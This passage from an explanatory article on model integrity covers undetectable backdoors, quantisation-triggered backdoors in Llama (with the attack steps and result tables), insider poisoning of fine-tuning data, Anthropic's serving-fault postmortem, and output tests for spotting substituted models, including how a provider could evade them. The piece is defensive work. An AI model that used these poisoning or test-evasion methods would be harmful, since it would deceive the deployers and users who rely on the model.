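The first applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures, the same tool that protects model files. Suppose a bank's model approves or rejects loan applications. The attacker adds a step that checks whether some unimportant details of an application, such as the last digits of several amounts, form a valid signature on the rest. If they do, the model gives the answer the attacker wants; otherwise it answers as before. A tester who can only submit applications would have to forge a signature to find any case where the altered model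 and the original differ. The proof assumes that secure signature schemes exist. It doesn't cover a tester who can read the model's internals and might notice the added step.

The second result does cover such a tester, but only for certain simple models. In one type, random Fourier features, the trainer draws a large set of random numbers and then trains a single layer on top of them. The attacker draws these numbers from a distribution with a hidden pattern. If a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard, as cryptographers have good reason to believe, no efficient test can tell the resulting model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing, even with all the weights and the training data. A similar result for networks with one hidden layer of random weights assumes that another problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard.

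These two results rule out a general method that examines any finished model and certifies it as clean, which makes evidence about how the model was made more valuable. Neither result shows that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone can hide one this well in a large language model whose weights are open to inspection.

Such evidence isn't sufficient either. In the second construction, the attacker trains on the real data with the standard algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. A provenance record listing the data, code and settings would be accurate. Repeating the run with the recorded random numbers would produce the same bytes, including the backdoor. To block this attack, the publisher could commit to its data and code before seeding a standard random number generator from a public draw it can't influence. This wouldn't protect against poisoned documents in the data.

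### Safe until someone quantises it

Some models behave well in the form the publisher signs but badly in the form people run. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this for quantised GGUF files. The attack relies on many different weights rounding to the same value. For example, if a format stores only multiples of 0.1, every weight between 0.25 and 0.35 becomes 0.3.

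The attacker works in three steps:

1. Train the model to misbehave.
2. Work out, for each weight, a range within which it should still round to the same value.
3. Train the model to behave well again, but keep every weight within its range.

The published full-precision model now behaves well. When somebody quantises it, the weights round back to those of the misbehaving model.

In the GGUF formats that the researchers attacked, each weight's rounding depends on its neighbours, so nobody can calculate the exact ranges. The researchers instead let each weight move only between its original and rounded values, and froze the weights that most affect the rounding. Some weights still changed codes, but too few to stop the attack.

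They tried it on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In one version the hidden behaviour was writing insecure code, and in another it was mentioning McDonald's:

| Bits per weight (nominal) | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, quantised | Mentions McDonald's, full precision | Mentions McDonald's, quantised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100.0% | 19.9% | 0.7% | 48.5% |
| 3 | 100.0% | 13.5% | 0.6% | 78.1% |
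| 4 | 99.9% | 20.0% | 0.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 17.9% | 0.7% | 84.6% |
| 6 | 100.0% | 19.0% | 0.7% | 80.5% |

The original model wrote secure code in 71.5% of cases, so the attacked model looked like an improvement. One attacked model could also target nine formats at once, though less reliably.

The person who quantises the model may be completely honest. Re-derivation therefore reveals nothing, as Liu and Tsai acknowledge.

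In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues attacked English-to-Ukrainian translation models. After quantisation, one model swapped friend and enemy in up to 85% of test messages, while its full-precision version showed no such errors. The messages were synthetic, which may have made the swap easier to learn. Whether an attack survived depended on the quantisation method, so an insider who knows the method has an advantage over an outsider who must guess it. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) describes an attack that needs only an adapter, so the base model is unmodified and its publisher's signature remains valid. *AGENTQ* (2026) extends such attacks to agents.

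The best defence is to test the exact file that will run. In the example above, a secure-coding test on the quantised file would have exposed the attack. A signed digest helps by identifying which file a test result belongs to. A publisher could truthfully sign a score of 100% for the full-precision file's digest, and a customer running the 4-bit file would see from its different digest that the score doesn't apply. The test still has to measure the right behaviour. The 4-bit file that wrote insecure code scored 36.5% on a standard programming test, close to the original model's 37.9%.

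A user can also try to remove hidden behaviour without knowing whether the model has any. Egashira and colleagues added small random changes to the weights before quantising, which pushed some of them out of the attacker's ranges. The right amount differed between models. For Llama, a typical change of 0.0001 restored the original level of security, but a change ten times as large noticeably damaged the model. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) and *ReQOR* (2026) propose more targeted repairs. Any repair creates a new file with a new digest, so the user has to test and approve the result as a separate version. If the repair uses random numbers, the provenance record must include them, or nobody can re-derive the file.

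### An insider with permission

Suppose an engineer at the company with the customer-service model maintains the model's fine-tuning examples. Company policy allows her to add examples if a colleague approves. She adds 250 conversations in which the model grants any refund to a customer who uses a certain phrase. The colleague skims the conversations and approves them. The training platform then records the data correctly and signs the model.

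This change is authorised, unlike the changes that ByteDance accused its intern of making, so a monitor that compares changes with approvals will not flag it.

Souly and colleagues tested a similar attack by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. The model still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger. The researchers note that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an attacker might get someone hired as a contractor, though few researchers have studied how feasible this is.

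Requiring approval from several people is the obvious defense, and it works best where the approvers can read what they approve. If 250 of 100,000 examples are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 1,000 at random has a 92% chance of seeing at least one, and an unexplained refund would probably look odd. Reading a random sample is almost useless for the data of a large model trained from scratch. The biggest training set in the study had room for about 155 million documents as long as the poisoned ones, so 1,000 random documents would have about a 0.16% chance of including a poisoned one.

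Someone other than the engineer should also choose the tests and run them on the final file, since she would know which phrase to avoid. These precautions fail if the two approvers collude or the second trusts the first without checking, but the signed record will still show who added the examples and who approved them.

### Correct weights, wrong answers

A model's answers depend on the software that runs it as well as on its weights. For each new token, the model calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving program picks one. Other software routes each request to a server, and a compiler has translated all these programs into machine instructions. A mistake in any of this software can change what customers read.

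Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes such a case without an attacker. Between August and early September 2025, three faults intermittently made the answers of its Claude models worse. InfoQ (2025) summarises them:

| Fault | Models and period |
|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different context window (the amount of text a model can take in) | 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August |
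| A wrong setting on some servers corrupted the choice of tokens | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 on 25–28 August, Sonnet 4 from 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug affected the step that selects the most probable tokens | Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks |

Hashing the weights would not have revealed any of these faults. Hardware attestation could have caught the wrong setting if the measurements had covered it and the reference values had included the correct setting. It would not have caught the compiler bug, because the affected program was the one Anthropic had approved. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of hardware, and the faults caused different symptoms on each, which made users' complaints hard to interpret.

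An operator can detect such faults by comparing the answers that customers get with those of a reference copy known to work.

### An output test with 250 answers

Such a comparison is difficult because a model normally chooses its words partly at random, so two correct copies can give different answers to the same question. The tester therefore has to compare a collection of answers from each copy.

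Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test for customers who suspect that a provider is running something other than the advertised model. The tester picks 25 prompts and collects about 10 answers to each from the service and from a reference copy, or 250 from each side. For two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same token. It then calculates

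*D* = average match within the reference answers + average match within the service's answers − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose the reference answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", and the service's answers are "the dog sat" and "the dog ran". The two answers on each side match in two positions. Across the four possible pairings, an answer from one side matches an answer from the other in 1.5 positions on average. *D* is therefore 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5) = 1. If both sides come from the same model, *D* averages zero.

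To find out how large *D* can get by chance, the tester draws both sets of answers from the reference copy 1,000 times and sets the threshold at the value that *D* exceeds in only 5% of the draws. An unaltered model then fails the test 5% of the time. In simulations with quantised and watermarked models, the test detected the change with a median probability of 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights, a difference that rarely matters to customers.

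A company that ran this test daily would get about 18 false alarms a year. It could run a second test after each alarm and act only if both fail, which would reduce false alarms to about one a year. But it would then have only a 60% chance of catching a typical change on a given day.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Meta's Llama models, repeating each test ten times at a stricter 1% significance level. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of the published weights. One service's answers differed from those of the real Llama 3 8B as much as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. The test doesn't show why, but a provider may have quantised the weights to save money, changed a setting or made a mistake.

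*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that when a provider randomly substituted an 8-bit copy, the probability of detecting the substitution stayed below 20% for smaller models. It was usually near 5%, the false-alarm rate of a test at the 5% level. Two correct installations of the same model could also give quite different results if they used different serving software.

The first problem arises partly because correct answers dilute the faulty ones. If a fraction *ε* of requests goes to the wrong model, the average difference between the two sides shrinks to *ε* times its full value, and *D*, a squared distance, to *ε*² times. With 16% of requests affected, as in the worst hour at Anthropic, *D* falls to 2.6% of its full value. The tester would need roughly 40 times as many answers, or about 10,000 from each side, for the same chance of detection. An operator can avoid this by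 testing each group of servers separately, but customers usually can't choose their server.

The output test also can't detect a backdoor whose trigger isn't among the prompts. If the reference copy has the same backdoor, even a prompt containing the trigger would show no difference. A dishonest provider who recognises the test prompts can use the genuine model for those prompts only.

A signed digest makes the result easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues didn't know which precision each provider used, so they compared every service with both the 32-bit and the 16-bit weights and counted a service as failing only if it differed from both. They acknowledge that this rule may have made the test less sensitive. If a provider signs a statement that it serves the file with digest 18c6, and the tester can get that file, one comparison is enough. A mismatch then points to the serving software,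 the settings or a false statement, rather than to quantisation that the provider has declared.

When the weights are secret, customers can only compare the model's current answers with those they saved earlier. If the answers have changed but the signed digest hasn't, they can ask the provider why.
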